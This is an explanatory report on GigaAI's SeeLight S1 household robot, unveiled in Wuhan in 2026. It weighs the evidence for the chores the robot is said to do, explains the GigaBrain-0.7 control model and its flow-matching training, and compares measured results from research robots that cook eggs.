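# Household tasks and home-mapping abilities of GigaAI's SeeLight S1 robot

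## The May 2026 unveiling and the robot itself

SeeLight S1 is a wheeled household robot with two arms. The Chinese company GigaAI unveiled it in Wuhan on 20 May 2026 and describes it as China's first general-purpose humanoid robot for the home. "General-purpose" means one machine cooks, does laundry and tidies up, whereas most household robots now on sale do a single job such as vacuuming. GigaAI also says the S1 can map an unfamiliar home, keep working after somebody moves the furniture, and stop when it touches a child or a pet. The company contrasts it with factory robots that repeat a stored sequence of movements.

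Most of the public evidence for these abilities comes from GigaAI, in a promotional video and statements by its executives. Reporters have watched the robot do a few chores in a flat in Wuhan. There are also measured success rates, but GigaAI obtained most of them on other robots.

### The developer, its partners and the names

Huang Guan, formerly head of visual perception at the driving-chip company Horizon Robotics, founded GigaAI in 2023 and leads it from Beijing, according to *Chinese Embodied AI, Robotics Developer GigaAI Raises USD518 Million Over Three Months* (Dou, 2026). Zhu Zheng speaks for the S1 in most reports. *China's first general-purpose humanoid robot undergoes real-home trials* (Shen and Du, 2026) lists Zhu as co-founder, chief scientist and CEO of the SeeLight brand. Some English reports shorten this to CEO of GigaAI, but Huang holds that post.

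GigaAI unveiled the SeeLight S1 with the Hubei Humanoid Robot Innovation Centre and the Hubei Humanoid Robotics Industry Alliance. eWeek's *China Is Testing Household Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes the two partners as co-developers, while tech360.tv's *China Targets Household Chores with New Humanoid Robots* says only that they took part in the unveiling. Neither article specifies what each organisation contributed.

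The provincial government opened the Centre in June 2025. *探访湖北人形机器人创新中心* (2026), an account of a visit by the overseas edition of the People's Daily (人民日报海外版), describes a training floor of 3,100 square metres with full-size mock-ups of shops, workplaces and homes. Over a hundred robots practise there, producing about 24,000 usable data records a day. In October 2025, GigaAI and the Centre agreed to build a "data factory" for robot training together, according to Gasgoo's *GigaAI Begins Large-Scale Deliveries*.

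Reports use several names for the company and the robot. The robot's Chinese name is 拾光S1, which some English reports write as Shiguang S1, and people address it as Xiaoguang when they give it orders. A company text on the Chinese news portal 中华网, *媒体聚焦丨红星美凯龙携手拾光 SeeLight，让通用机器人离“家”更近一步* (2026), explains the name as a wish that families will pick up again the time that housework takes. GigaAI's own Chinese name is 极佳视界, or Jijia Shijie, so its Wuhan company appears as Hubei Jijia Shijie Robotics in a post on a personal site, *wuhan debuts shiguang s1 home humanoid robot* (2026), and as Hubei Giga World Robot Co in China Daily's *Robot housekeepers set to enter homes in trial* (2026). Sharma, writing for the design site Homecrux, calls the developer GigaBrain, but that is the name of GigaAI's family of robot-control models.

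### The body

The S1 has a rounded, humanoid upper body with two arms, on a wheeled base. This means it doesn't have to balance on legs, but it presumably can't use stairs. The arms end in grippers without separate fingers.

Nearly all the published figures come from one visit on 5 June, when a China News Service reporter saw the robot in a 150-square-metre flat in Wuhan. *全国首个家庭通用机器人在武汉开启体验* (武, 2026) gives its height as 1.67 metres and its footprint as less than one square metre. The robot moves almost silently and runs for eight hours on a two-hour charge, though it is unclear from the report whether the eight hours include idle time.

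The planned improvements suggest some of the current robot's limits. The team told 武 that it would next cut the base's volume by 60 per cent, to suit narrow passages and small flats, and extend battery life by 70 per cent. It also wants to increase the working range by 40 per cent, so that the robot can fetch things and wipe windows up to a height of 2.2 metres. The team did not define the 40 per cent, but if it refers to height, the S1 can now work up to about 1.57 metres, below the top shelf of many kitchen cupboards.

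GigaAI has not published the robot's weight, top speed, arm length, number of joints or the load each arm can lift. It also has not described the cameras, the other sensors or the computer that runs the control model. The technology magazine Stuff found that GigaAI's website listed only another robot, the very similar-looking Maker H01, without its strength or weight. Weight and speed matter in a home because together they determine how hard the robot can hit somebody. Where the control model runs also matters, because if it runs on a remote server, the robot depends on the home's internet connection and its camera images leave the house.

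Zhu hopes to cut the hardware cost to below 100,000 yuan (about $14,700), roughly half the present level, by June 2027, according to eWeek. The target is at the top of the 50,000 to 100,000 yuan range that the public finds acceptable, according to a company survey cited by China Daily.

### How such a robot acquires a skill

Embodied AI perceives and acts through a physical body. Unlike a chatbot, it changes the scene in front of it with each action, and it can't undo some mistakes, such as dropping a cup.

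The usual control system in this field is a vision-language-action model (VLA), a neural network that takes in camera images and an instruction in words and outputs movements for the robot's joints. It typically produces a short burst of movement, then takes in new images before producing the next, so it can adjust when a shirt slips or a cup has moved. *3个月狂揽35亿，全球顶配资本集体重仓极佳视界* (2026), from the technology site Zhidongxi (智东西), describes GigaBrain-0, the first of GigaAI's control models, as a VLA. Zhu told Shen and Du that the S1 runs on one of GigaAI's own models, but did not name a version.

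A VLA learns largely by imitation, and much of what it imitates comes from teleoperation. A person controls the robot with hand controllers or a virtual-reality headset while the system records camera images and joint movements. On the Centre's training floor, 人民日报海外版 reported seeing a trainer stand behind a robot and steer its arm to a product on a supermarket shelf while cameras on both of the robot's wrists recorded the movement. Operators can use the same equipment to help a robot that gets stuck during ordinary work.

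Recording people at work is slow and expensive, but developers can generate artificial training footage with a world model. This is a network that predicts what the robot will see next, for instance how a towel will look after the gripper pulls one corner. The control model can also use these predictions to compare the likely results of different movements before the arm moves. GigaAI's world models, its other line of research, are called GigaWorld.

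Post-training is the last stage, in which the developer trains a general model further on examples of one task, one robot or one room. Shen and Du report that the S1 robots in the Wuhan flat learned their chores in less than a month of on-site training. This was probably post-training, though GigaAI has not described the procedure. A demonstration in that flat may therefore not show how well the robots would work in other homes, because a model can perform much worse outside the room where it trained.

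### The chores, and the evidence for each

eWeek and tech360.tv list the same six chores from the company's video. In the kitchen the robot chops vegetables and fries eggs, in the bedroom it opens the curtains and makes the bed, and it also fills a washing machine and hangs up the wet clothes. humanoid.guide's *GigaAI SeeLight S1 begins home pilot deployment in Wuhan, China* has the same six, by way of Fast Company. All three outlets are describing GigaAI's own footage, so their agreement counts as one piece of evidence.

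China Daily gives a longer list, also from a promotional video, which follows the robot through a household's day. In the morning it makes the bed, warms bread, stir-fries tomatoes and eggs, pours milk and sets the food on the table. After the family leaves, it does the laundry, tidies the bathroom, cleans the toilet and uses wet wipes on its grippers. Later it straightens the sofa and the tea table, feeds the fish and waters the plants. It is unclear whether this is the same video or a second one.

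There is much less evidence about the launch itself. *Robot housekeepers in China set to enter homes in trial* (Chen and Liu, 2026), a reprint of the China Daily article, includes a photograph of the S1 hanging out clothes at its debut on 20 May. *China's GigaAI Sends 100 Humanoid Robots Into Homes for Real-World Chore Trial* (eWeek, 2026) includes a picture, possibly the same one, of the robot putting a button-down shirt on a balcony rack. A still photograph can show that the robot was beside the laundry at the debut, but not how long the job took or whether anyone was controlling the robot.

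| Chore | In company video | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Chopping vegetables | Yes | None |
| Frying eggs | Yes | None |
| Loading a washing machine | Yes | None |
| Hanging laundry | Yes | Photograph from the launch |
| Making a bed | Yes | None |
| Opening curtains | Yes | None |
| Heating food in a microwave | Yes | Reporter's visit, June |
| Putting food on the table | Yes | Reporter's visit, June |
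| Pouring milk | Yes | None |
| Folding dry clothes | Yes | Press report from the Wuhan flat, June |
| Tidying a bathroom, cleaning a toilet | Yes | None |
| Cleaning its own grippers | Yes | None |
| Straightening a sofa and tea table | Yes | None |
| Feeding fish | Yes | Team still teaching it in June |
| Watering plants | Yes | None |
| Clearing the table, loading a dishwasher | Not mentioned | Press report from the Wuhan flat, June |
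| Talking with children and older relatives | Not mentioned | Stated only |
| Caring for older relatives | Not mentioned | Stated only |

In the video that China Daily describes, the robot feeds fish. Yet on 5 June the project manager, Shang Dengke, told 武 that the team was "currently" teaching the robot to feed goldfish, arrange flowers and put away toys. The two accounts are compatible, since the robot had to succeed only once for the video but would have to succeed every day in a home. This suggests that a chore's appearance in the video is weak evidence that the robot had mastered it.

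Wu also said the robot could complete seven subtasks independently, among them heating food, washing dishes, folding clothes and wiping tables. The videos show about sixteen chores. Some of the difference may come from how one counts, but seven looks like the better guide to what worked in early June.

### What a demonstration video can hide

Cutting between shots is the simplest way to make a robot look more reliable on film than it is. Heating food alone takes the S1 more than ten separate steps, according to 武, and each added step raises the chance of a failure. If a robot got each of twelve steps right 95 per cent of the time, it would complete all twelve in only about 54 per cent of attempts. A director can hide the failures by filming the steps one by one and joining them afterwards.

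Repeated takes have a similar effect. A robot that succeeds at a chore one time in five has an 89 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten takes, and viewers see only a successful take.

Playback speed matters in videos of household robots because the robots are slow. Shen and Du mention media reports of users who waited over ten minutes for a robot to fold a single garment, though they do not make clear which robots these were. A video played at ten times normal speed would show a ten-minute fold in one minute.

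Teleoperation is harder to detect, since a robot under remote control looks much like one running on its own model. GigaAI's partner owns the equipment for it and employs people who steer robots through chores all day, but there is no sign that anyone did so for the video. Ye Yun, GigaAI's vice-president for research and development, told China Daily that the robot completes long, multistep housework independently. That claim is about the robot's general abilities and doesn't establish how the company made the video.

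Rehearsing in a prepared room can make a robot look more capable than it is, even when the footage is continuous, at normal speed and free of remote control. The crew can put the pan where it was during training, choose a shirt that folds easily, and set the lighting to match the training data. This isn't dishonest in a promotional film, but it means the film shows almost nothing about how the robot would perform in another kitchen.

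GigaAI could settle most of these doubts by captioning its footage with the playback speed, the number of takes and the degree of human control. Press accounts of the footage report no disclosure of these details, or of how much the robot had practised in the rooms shown.

### Maker H01, the nearest relative

GigaAI unveiled Maker H01, a robot with a head, a waist and two arms, in November 2025. It shipped the first unit to the Hubei Centre about two months later, according to Gasgoo, which describes the robot as a general platform for industrial, commercial and domestic use. The company has since divided its range, and 智东西 presents SeeLight as its home brand and the Maker series as its industrial one. In April 2026 GigaAI announced that H01 robots were going into a factory of FAW Tooling Die, part of the carmaker FAW, to unstack boxes and carry them between work areas.

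GigaAI has published no measured success rates for the S1, but it ran some of its published tests of the GigaBrain models on H01. GigaAI developed both robots, which look much alike and run its control models. If a GigaBrain model often fails at handling cloth on H01, the S1 would probably not handle cloth reliably with the same model and similar training.

H01's results are still only loose evidence of what the S1 can do. A VLA outputs movements for a particular body, and a different arm length, camera position or gripper changes which movements work. GigaAI has not said whether the S1 shares H01's arms, sensors or joints. The S1 may also run a newer model than the one in a given paper, so H01's figures would understate its abilities. But the figures could just as well overstate them, because researchers usually test on a fixed set of objects in a prepared space, and a lived-in flat is harder.

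## Preparing breakfast from one spoken request

The S1's best-documented chore is preparing a small breakfast, which it did in early June 2026 in the Wuhan flat, a model apartment. After 武 gave it the order in person, the robot rolled to a counter, picked up bread, heated chicken wings in a microwave and brought the food to the table in under eight minutes. Meanwhile, a second S1 took clothes out of a dryer, folded them and put them in a wardrobe. Shen and Du also describe both robots, but they relied on reporting by 武's agency, so the two articles count as one outside observation.

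The accounts disagree about what the robot was told to do. Shen and Du give the request as "Xiaoguang, please prepare breakfast", whereas 武 quotes a request to fetch some bread and then heat the chicken wings in the microwave. Only the shorter request would require the robot to work out what breakfast consists of and what to do first, because the longer one specifies the food, the sequence and the appliance. The team may have run the demonstration more than once, with different wording. But if 武's version was the only request, the robot carried out a two-part instruction and didn't plan a meal.

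Even fulfilling the shorter request would be weak evidence of planning, because the developers could have paired the word "breakfast" with this one menu during training. A visitor could test for this by asking for breakfast without chicken or by moving the bread to a cupboard.

Eight minutes is slow for a person but fairly quick for a household robot. If the whole job took fifteen steps, the robot averaged about half a minute per step, including the wait for the microwave. The media reports of slow folding that Shen and Du mention also describe a robot taking over five minutes to tidy four books, and water spilling as a robot reached for a mug.

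Neither account gives the number of attempts or failures. For comparison, the American company Sunday put its rival Memo robot into 20 unfamiliar homes in autumn 2026, where it did 121 clothes-folding jobs and needed remote control for only 0.2 per cent of the working time, according to 周 (2026), in *狂叠近2000件衣服！华人博士造的机器人，这回真进家门干活了*. The remote-control figure measures autonomy, not how well Memo folded, but it covers many runs, whereas the Wuhan breakfast is a single run.

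### What a month of on-site training implies

Zhu described a loop in which the robot perceives the room, interprets the request, plans the steps and moves its body accordingly. "It is not completing pre-written scripts," Zhu told Shen and Du. Ye Yun similarly told Chen and Liu that the model joins perception, comprehension and execution and doesn't depend on preset routes.

The claim is probably true if "script" means a stored list of arm positions. A robot replaying such a list would miss the bread if somebody had moved it ten centimetres, whereas a robot using a VLA can adjust its reach to the new position.

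The on-site training matters more if the claim is read broadly, to mean that the robot could make breakfast in any kitchen. The two robots learned their chores in the flat in less than a month, and 武 reports that each step of heating food took more than a thousand rounds of training. It is unclear whether a round was a demonstration by a human operator or an attempt by the robot, or whether all the rounds took place in the flat. They could have fit into that month, since a thousand complete breakfasts at eight minutes each would take one robot 133 hours, or about 17 working days. That is plenty of time for a model to learn where one particular microwave stands and how its door opens.

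GigaAI's tests on its Maker H01 robot suggest that task-specific training makes a large difference. *GigaBrain-0.7* (Ye, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes the August 2026 version of the company's control model. After training on examples of the specific task, the model succeeded in 85 per cent of attempts at preparing and heating food. Without such training, its success rate averaged 13.3 per cent on three out-of-distribution tasks, including heating food in a microwave. The tasks and settings differed, so training may not account for the whole gap.

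The developers could also script the plan for a demonstration, giving the robot a fixed list of steps (get the bread, open the microwave, put in the chicken) and leaving only the movements to the learned model. Someone watching an undisturbed run couldn't tell whether the robot had planned the steps itself.

Disrupting the robot's work is a better test. When the Chinese company Galbot showed a robot doing a breakfast routine at a trade fair, the more revealing moments came after the sequence was disrupted, according to KrASIA's *What, exactly, should count as the “ChatGPT moment” for embodied intelligence?*. Ye Yun told Chen and Liu that the S1 keeps working until it finishes, even when someone deliberately disrupts it. Neither account of the breakfast mentions anyone trying to disrupt the robot. A reporter could have moved the bread back to the counter while the chicken was heating, to see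 whether the robot fetched it again.

### How GigaBrain-0.7 would handle the request

GigaAI has not disclosed which version of GigaBrain ran on the S1 in May and June. In May the GigaBrain-0 series was GigaAI's current line of action models, and GigaBrain-1 was due in the third quarter, according to Machine Heart's *How Data and Algorithms Enable Embodied Intelligence Scaling*. Ye and colleagues don't mention the S1 in their paper on version 0.7, although its authors include Zhu and Shang Dengke, the S1's project manager. The robots in the flat may have run an early form of 0.7 or an older model. GigaBrain-0.7 therefore shows how a GigaAI robot can turn a request into movement, but the robots in Wuhan may have worked differently.

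The model has three parts. System 2, which does the planning, is a vision-language model, which takes in images and text and outputs text. It has three billion parameters, the numbers a network learns in training. From the camera image and the request, System 2 writes a short description of the relevant objects, then one subtask. In an example from Ye and colleagues, the request is to hang an item on a hanger, the description mentions hats and bags, and the subtask is to pick up the red hat. For breakfast, the first subtask might be to pick up the bread.

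In training, GigaAI sometimes supplied both the request and the subtask, and sometimes only the request, so that System 2 had to infer the subtask. The part of the model that controls movement can therefore follow subtasks written by a person. This would make it easy to script the robot's plan without scripting its movements, though there is no evidence that GigaAI did so in Wuhan.

System 3 is a world model with five billion parameters. It takes the current image, the robot's joint positions and the subtask, and generates a short video of what should happen next. The last frame shows the intended result, such as the bread between the jaws of the gripper. System 3 also estimates how far the subtask has advanced. If the estimate rises over a stretch of movement, that stretch gets the label 1; otherwise, it gets 0.

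The labels teach the model to tell useful movements from useless ones. During task-specific training, the movement part learns from recordings with both labels. When the robot is working, the label is always 1, which biases the output towards the kinds of movements that made progress in training. GigaBrain-0.7 does not generate several possible movements and choose the one with the best score.

System 1 produces the movements. It combines another three-billion-parameter vision-language network with an "action expert" of 0.5 billion parameters. It receives the current image, a summary of recent images, the subtask, the joint positions, an identifier for the type of robot, and the picture and label from System 3. It outputs an action chunk, a short series of movements for the robot's arms and other moving parts. After each chunk it takes in new images, as in the loop that Zhu and Ye Yun describe.

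### Generating a movement by flow matching

A robot can often do something in more than one good way, such as gripping a mug from the left or the right. A network that learned the average of its examples might send the gripper into the middle of the mug. Flow matching avoids this by starting from random numbers and changing them gradually into one plausible movement.

In training, the developers take a recorded movement and mix it with noise:

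$$a^{\tau}_{t:t+H} = \tau\, a_{t:t+H} + (1-\tau)\,\epsilon$$

Here $a_{t:t+H}$ is the recorded chunk, a list of the robot's actions from time $t$ over a horizon of length $H$, and $\epsilon$ is an equally long list of random numbers from a normal distribution. $a^{\tau}_{t:t+H}$ is the mixture of the two at mixing level $\tau$, which runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the recorded movement).

The action expert then learns which way to push the mixture to get back to the recording. Training minimises this error:

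$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{FM}} = \mathbb{E}_{a,\epsilon,\tau}\left[\left\| v_\theta\left(a^{\tau}_{t:t+H},\, c,\, \tau\right) - \left(a_{t:t+H} - \epsilon\right)\right\|_2^2\right]$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{FM}}$ is the flow-matching loss, which training reduces. $v_\theta$ is the direction of change predicted by the network, whose parameters are $\theta$. The context $c$ is everything else the network receives, such as the images and the subtask. The difference $a_{t:t+H} - \epsilon$ is the correct direction, since it leads straight from the noise to the recording. The double bars with the raised 2 give the squared size of the error, and $\mathbb{E}_{a,\epsilon,\tau}$ is the average over recordings, noise samples and mixing levels.

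Suppose the recording has the gripper open to 8 centimetres and the random starting value is 2. At $\tau = 0.25$ the mixture is $0.25 \times 8 + 0.75 \times 2 = 3.5$, and the correct direction is $8 - 2 = 6$. When the robot is working, there is no recording, so the program draws a random value and uses the network to predict a direction. It moves the value a little that way, then repeats the prediction and the move until $\tau$ reaches 1. With perfect predictions, a starting value of 2 would end at 8. The real model does this for every number in the chunk at once, and different starting noise can lead to the left-hand grip or the right-hand one.

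### Memory, speed and the robot's computer

A closed microwave looks much the same before and after the chicken goes in, so a robot that used only the current image might open the door, find the chicken, close the door and start again. GigaBrain-0.7 has a short-term visual memory for cases like this. Layers in its image encoder blend information from recent frames into the current one and then discard the older frames, so the rest of the network doesn't have to process several times as many images.

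In an example from Ye and colleagues, a robot without the memory kept returning to the same position and repeating an action, while one with it stopped repeating the action and went on with the task. The example doesn't measure a success rate. They also don't give the length of the memory in seconds. If it is shorter than a microwave cycle, the robot would need some other cue that the chicken is already inside, such as the light or the countdown.

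One pass through System 1 takes 0.221 seconds. GigaAI tested two faster ways of connecting the action expert to the vision-language network, which took 0.073 and 0.108 seconds, but both did much worse. On a desk-clearing task, for example, each succeeded in 20 per cent of attempts, against 50 per cent for the slower design. The 0.221 seconds comes from a comparison of System 1 designs, so it probably leaves out the time System 3 needs to generate its video. Ye and colleagues don't say which computer they used, and the same network could be several times slower on a small, battery-powered one.

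GigaAI also has not published whether the S1 ran its model on its own computer in May and June. The closest evidence is from September, when GigaAI agreed to work with the chip company D-Robotics on running GigaBrain-0.7 aboard robots. Gasgoo's *D-Robotics and GiGAAI Enter Strategic Partnership* (2026) lists the S1 among the robots involved and identifies the computer as the RDK S600, which can do 560 trillion operations per second. The partners still planned to convert the model for this computer, compress it, and reduce its memory and power use.

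This suggests that an efficient on-board version of 0.7 wasn't ready in September, but the June robots could still have run without a server if they carried a different computer or used a smaller model. Size is a constraint, though. At two bytes per parameter, a common format, System 1 alone would take up 7 gigabytes and System 3 another 10. GigaAI might be able to leave System 3 off the robot, because it trained System 1 to work without the picture, the progress label or both.

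GigaAI has released the base model for download as *GigaBrain 0.7 3.5B Base*, so anyone with suitable hardware could time that part of the system.

### Training data and earlier versions

GigaAI trained GigaBrain-0.7 on 37,257 hours of recorded or generated activity and about 272 million image-text samples. Slightly more than half of the hours come from real robots.

| Source | Hours | Share |
|---|---|---|
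| Real robots | 20,536 | 55.1% |
| People using hand-held grippers with cameras | 8,252 | 22.1% |
| Video generated by a world model | 4,153 | 11.1% |
| First-person video of people at work | 2,862 | 7.7% |
| Physics simulation | 1,454 | 3.9% |

Maker H01 supplied 43.8 per cent of the real-robot frames. If all the robots recorded at the same frame rate, that would be about 9,000 hours, or a quarter of the whole collection. The S1 doesn't appear among the 16 types of robot in the data, although Machine Heart describes it as one of GigaAI's sources of real-robot recordings. GigaAI may have filed the S1's recordings under H01, or it may not have used them for this version.

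The real-robot data consist of 1.81 million episodes averaging about 41 seconds each. An eight-minute breakfast is nearly twelve times as long, so most recordings can cover only a piece of it, about the size of a subtask, and System 2 has to put the pieces in order.

Much of the design came from two earlier versions. GigaBrain-0, from October 2025, used world models to make extra training data, for instance by changing the viewpoint of a real recording or turning a video of a person into one of a robot. It also learned to write out intermediate reasoning before acting. GigaBrain-0.5M*, from February 2026, fed the world model's predictions of future states and progress into the action model, which controls movement. GigaAI then improved the action model over several rounds, using recordings of the robot's own attempts and of human interventions.

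GigaBrain-0.7 uses separate systems for planning, prediction and movement, and looks further ahead than 0.5M* did. It also changes how the parts learn together. Training a language model on robot movements can damage its understanding of language and images. One remedy is to block the training signal from the action expert before it reaches the vision-language network. GigaBrain-0.7 weakens the signal instead, so that the network can adapt to robot work while keeping most of what it learned earlier.

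### Why long chores fail

If a chore has $n$ steps and the robot gets each one right with probability $p$, independently of the others, it completes the chore with probability $p^n$. With ten steps at 95 per cent each, it would succeed about 60 per cent of the time ($0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$). If asked for breakfast every day, it would fail about twelve times a month. To succeed 95 per cent of the time without correcting any mistakes, it would need to get each step right about 99.5 per cent of the time.

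Retrying changes the figure a great deal. Let $r$ be the share of failures that the robot both notices and is able to put right, and give it one more attempt at each, with the same chance of success as before. The probability of finishing the chore becomes

$$P = \left[p + (1-p)\,r\,p\right]^n$$

The first term inside the brackets represents success at the first attempt, and the second represents a failure followed by a successful second attempt. The results below use $p = 0.95$ and $n = 10$.

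| Failures noticed and retried | Whole chore succeeds | Failed breakfasts in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 12 |
| Half | 77% | 7 |
| Four in five | 89% | 3 to 4 |
| All | 98% | Fewer than 1 |

So a robot with mediocre movements can still be fairly dependable if it notices its mistakes. But the formula probably overestimates how much retries help. A robot that misjudged the position of a handle is likely to misjudge it again, and a retry won't help if the robot has dropped the chicken on the floor. Robots can also fail to notice a mistake for several steps, and may, for instance, heat and serve an empty plate.

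This arithmetic may partly explain why some people in the industry expect robots to understand requests long before they are useful at home. The head of a leading Chinese maker of robot control models expects humanoids to complete most general tasks from spoken instructions as soon as 2027, but to take much longer to become useful in households, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese 'robot brain' startup sees ChatGPT-style breakthrough as soon as next year* (2026).

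GigaBrain-0.7 can sometimes recover from mistakes. In one of Ye and colleagues' examples, a robot drops the lid of a box, and the predicted progress falls sharply, then rises once the robot has retrieved the lid. But the progress label stays at 1 while the robot works, so a falling estimate doesn't itself trigger a retry. Recovery depends on System 1, which receives an image of the fallen lid and must have learned how to respond.

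H01's 85 per cent success rate on food preparation and heating already includes any such recoveries. On the same robot, an earlier GigaBrain version scored 40 per cent and π0.5, a rival model, scored 50 per cent. At 85 per cent, a robot making breakfast every day would fail about once a week. Ye and colleagues typically ran 10 to 20 trials per task, so 85 per cent probably means 17 successes out of 20. With so few trials, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 64 to 95 per cent.

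The largest improvements came when people corrected the robot at the points where it failed. GigaAI first let the model attempt four tasks and trained it on its own successes and failures, which raised average success from 30 per cent to 57.5 per cent. Operators then stepped in during further attempts, and average success rose to 100 per cent after their corrections. These results are the most concrete support for Zhu's statement that the S1 can continue learning through use, though the learning required human operators and further rounds of training.

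The four tasks were packing a gift box, fastening a cable tie and two mechanical assembly jobs. None was a kitchen chore, and only one ran on H01. Ten successes in ten trials are also consistent with a true success rate as low as 74 per cent. The same method might work for breakfast, but each new kitchen could cause failures that no operator has yet corrected.

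## Frying eggs

The public evidence that the S1 can cook eggs is GigaAI's own footage. eWeek lists chopping vegetables and frying eggs among the chores shown, while the video China Daily describes includes stir-fried tomatoes and eggs. These may be the same scene, in which case the vegetables could be the tomatoes and the fried eggs could be scrambled. Scrambling eggs takes less careful handling than frying them whole, because the yolks don't have to stay intact.

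Neither outlet describes the robot cracking an egg, pouring it into the pan, adjusting the heat or lifting the food onto a plate. "Stir-fried" implies stirring, and China Daily adds that the robot puts food on the dining table. Otherwise, both outlets name a dish without specifying how much of it the robot made, so a person could have beaten the eggs, heated the oil and turned off the stove.

The June demonstration in the Wuhan flat doesn't show whether the S1 can fry eggs. Shen and Du mention fried chicken, but the robot only reheated it in a microwave.

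### From the shell to the pan

An eggshell withstands an even squeeze but breaks under light pressure at one point. A gripper therefore has to hold the egg firmly enough not to drop it and gently enough not to crush it. The S1's grippers have no separate fingers, so the robot probably couldn't crack an egg one-handed. It would need to knock the egg against an edge and pull the halves apart with both arms.

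Robots may be able to do this without a sense of touch. In a July 2026 Scientific American interview, *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the roboticist Benjie Holson describes robots from Physical Intelligence that have no force sensors. Cameras on their wrists show how the gripper's rubber and the object deform, and the control model infers the force from that. This is probably harder with an egg than with a slice of bread, because a shell hardly bends before it cracks, so the model would have to infer the force from the rubber alone.

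Once the shell is open, the robot can't grip the egg. It can move the liquid only by tilting a bowl or pushing with a tool, and it has to stop pouring slightly before the right amount has left the bowl. If the robot holds the spatula's blade too high, the egg sticks to the pan. If it presses too hard, it may push the pan off the burner, so the other arm has to hold the handle, next to hot oil.

In *Vela* (2026), a wheeled robot with two arms, like the S1, makes an egg cake from ready-mixed batter, which avoids having to crack eggs. It ladles the batter into a pan, adds the other ingredients, grips the pan with its left hand and lifts the cake onto a plate with a spatula in its right. The researchers tested each of these four stages separately, ten times each, so the tests don't measure how often the robot could complete all four in a row.

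Practice is also expensive because operators can crack each egg only once, whereas they can put the same chicken wings in a microwave repeatedly. Holson says that a task like this typically takes hundreds of teleoperated demonstrations. If cracking took as many rounds of practice as each step of heating food did, the team would use more than a thousand eggs on that step alone.

### Judging when the egg is done

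Beaten egg sets in well under a minute in a hot wok. GigaBrain-0.7 computes movements fast enough for this, but the arms are slow. In the June demonstration, the S1 took an estimated half a minute per step. At that pace, a robot would have to pick up the spatula before pouring in the egg, because otherwise the egg might set while the robot fetched it.

Epoch AI's *Where autonomy works* says robots are typically three to ten times slower than people, but argues that this matters less in a home, where the robot can work while its owner is out. That argument holds for laundry but not for eggs, which can overcook if the robot is too slow. Cooking over a low flame would give the robot more time, but it changes the texture of the food and wouldn't work for every dish.

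The robot also has to judge doneness from appearance. An ordinary camera can show that the egg has turned from clear to white or from wet to firm, but it can't measure the pan's temperature. A pan stays hot after the burner goes off, so the cook has to stop slightly before the egg looks ready. A model can learn this timing from recordings of skilled cooks, but if it was trained only with a light pan, it might stop too late with a heavier one, which holds more heat.

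Dry-AIREC, a laboratory robot, has done at least part of this task. In *Realtime Motion Generation with Active Perception Using Attention Mechanism for Cooking Robot* (2023), it scrambled real eggs, including with ingredients that weren't in its training. Its network learned from demonstrations and continually adjusted how much weight to give each sensor. The robot first stirred the whole pot. As the egg began to set, it switched to flipping and splitting particular areas without having been programmed to do so.

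Cooking can't be reversed, so a robot that overcooks an egg would have to notice the mistake, throw the egg away and start again with a clean pan.

### Measured results for a similar dish

In *ActiveWAM*, Wu, Ge and Li (2026) measured how often a two-armed robot on a fixed base could make a dish similar to the S1's tomatoes and eggs. The robot sliced a cucumber, fried an egg and stir-fried the two together. Its control model learns to aim a camera on a motorised head as well as move the arms, so that the robot can keep both the egg and the pan in view.

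Each part of the dish consisted of two subtasks, and the robot attempted each part 20 times. Wu and colleagues ran the same trials with other control models, including π0.5, which GigaAI also used for comparison in its own tests.

| Part of the dish | First subtask completed | Both subtasks completed | Both completed with π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slicing the cucumber | 11 of 20 | 7 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
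| Frying the egg | 15 of 20 | 11 of 20 | 7 of 20 |
| Combining and stir-frying | 14 of 20 | 12 of 20 | 11 of 20 |

Slicing was harder than frying for all five models in the comparison. The vegetable chopping in GigaAI's footage may therefore be at least as hard as frying the eggs.

If success in one part didn't affect the next, the robot would complete the whole dish in about 12 per cent of attempts ($0.35 \times 0.55 \times 0.60 \approx 0.12$). At that rate, a film crew would still have roughly a 70 per cent chance of filming the whole dish at least once in ten takes.

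The researchers also helped their robot by training a separate control policy for each subtask and fixing in advance how it would switch between them. People did some of the work between the three parts of the dish. The task description includes cracking an egg, but a picture caption refers to "egg mixture", so it is unclear whether the robot handled a shell. Wu and colleagues counted completed subtasks but did not report assessing the food, so a burnt egg could have counted as a success.

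Of the 30 failures across the three parts, 12 were errors in handling objects. In 10, the robot stopped too early, which in a home could mean leaving food on a lit stove. In five, the target was outside the area the camera could cover, and the other three were hardware faults.

These results don't give a success rate for the S1, which has a different body and control model. Even the frying figure is imprecise, since 11 successes in 20 trials are compatible with a true rate of about 34 to 74 per cent. But the results suggest that cooking eggs reliably was still difficult for a research robot in October 2026, five months after GigaAI's video.

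GigaAI's earlier tests provide little evidence of whether the S1 can fry eggs. *GigaBrain-0* (2025) lists real-robot tasks that include preparing juice, clearing a table and folding laundry, but not frying. The company ran these experiments on two other types of robot.

### Cook and the wok at the World Robot Conference

In March 2026, two other Chinese developers, the Zhejiang Humanoid Robot Innovation Center in Ningbo and the kitchen appliance maker Fotile, showed a humanoid called Cook preparing food live. According to China Daily's *Ningbo pioneers smart home living with robot chefs* (2026), the robot completed a 22-step dish autonomously in a real kitchen, including opening the fridge, selecting the ingredients, adjusting the heat of the stove and plating the food.

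This is better evidence than the S1's egg footage, because there was an audience and the account covers the work from fridge to plate. But it doesn't show that Cook adapted to the food, since the robot may have adjusted the heat only because that was the next step in the recipe.

China Daily doesn't give the number of attempts. The success rates it reports, above 99.99 per cent, are for the centre's robots in industrial work such as car assembly and quality inspection. If Cook had a 95 per cent chance of completing each of the dish's 22 steps and couldn't recover from a failure, it would finish the dish about one time in three.

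The cooking machine that Xianglu Robotics showed at the World Robot Conference in Beijing in August provides more direct evidence of adaptation. China Daily's *Robot chefs bring intuition to the mix* (2026) reports that a demonstrator poured 100 millilitres of water into the wok while the machine was making mapo tofu, and the machine changed the heat and cooking time until the sauce had thickened properly. A machine on a fixed timer would have stopped on schedule and left the sauce watery.

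The machine has three industrial cameras that record 30 frames per second, along with other sensors. Its software, CookingMuse, uses their data to adjust the heat, cooking time, stirring speed and liquid seasoning. The test would have been stronger if a visitor had chosen the disturbance, because extra water is an obvious case for developers to train for.

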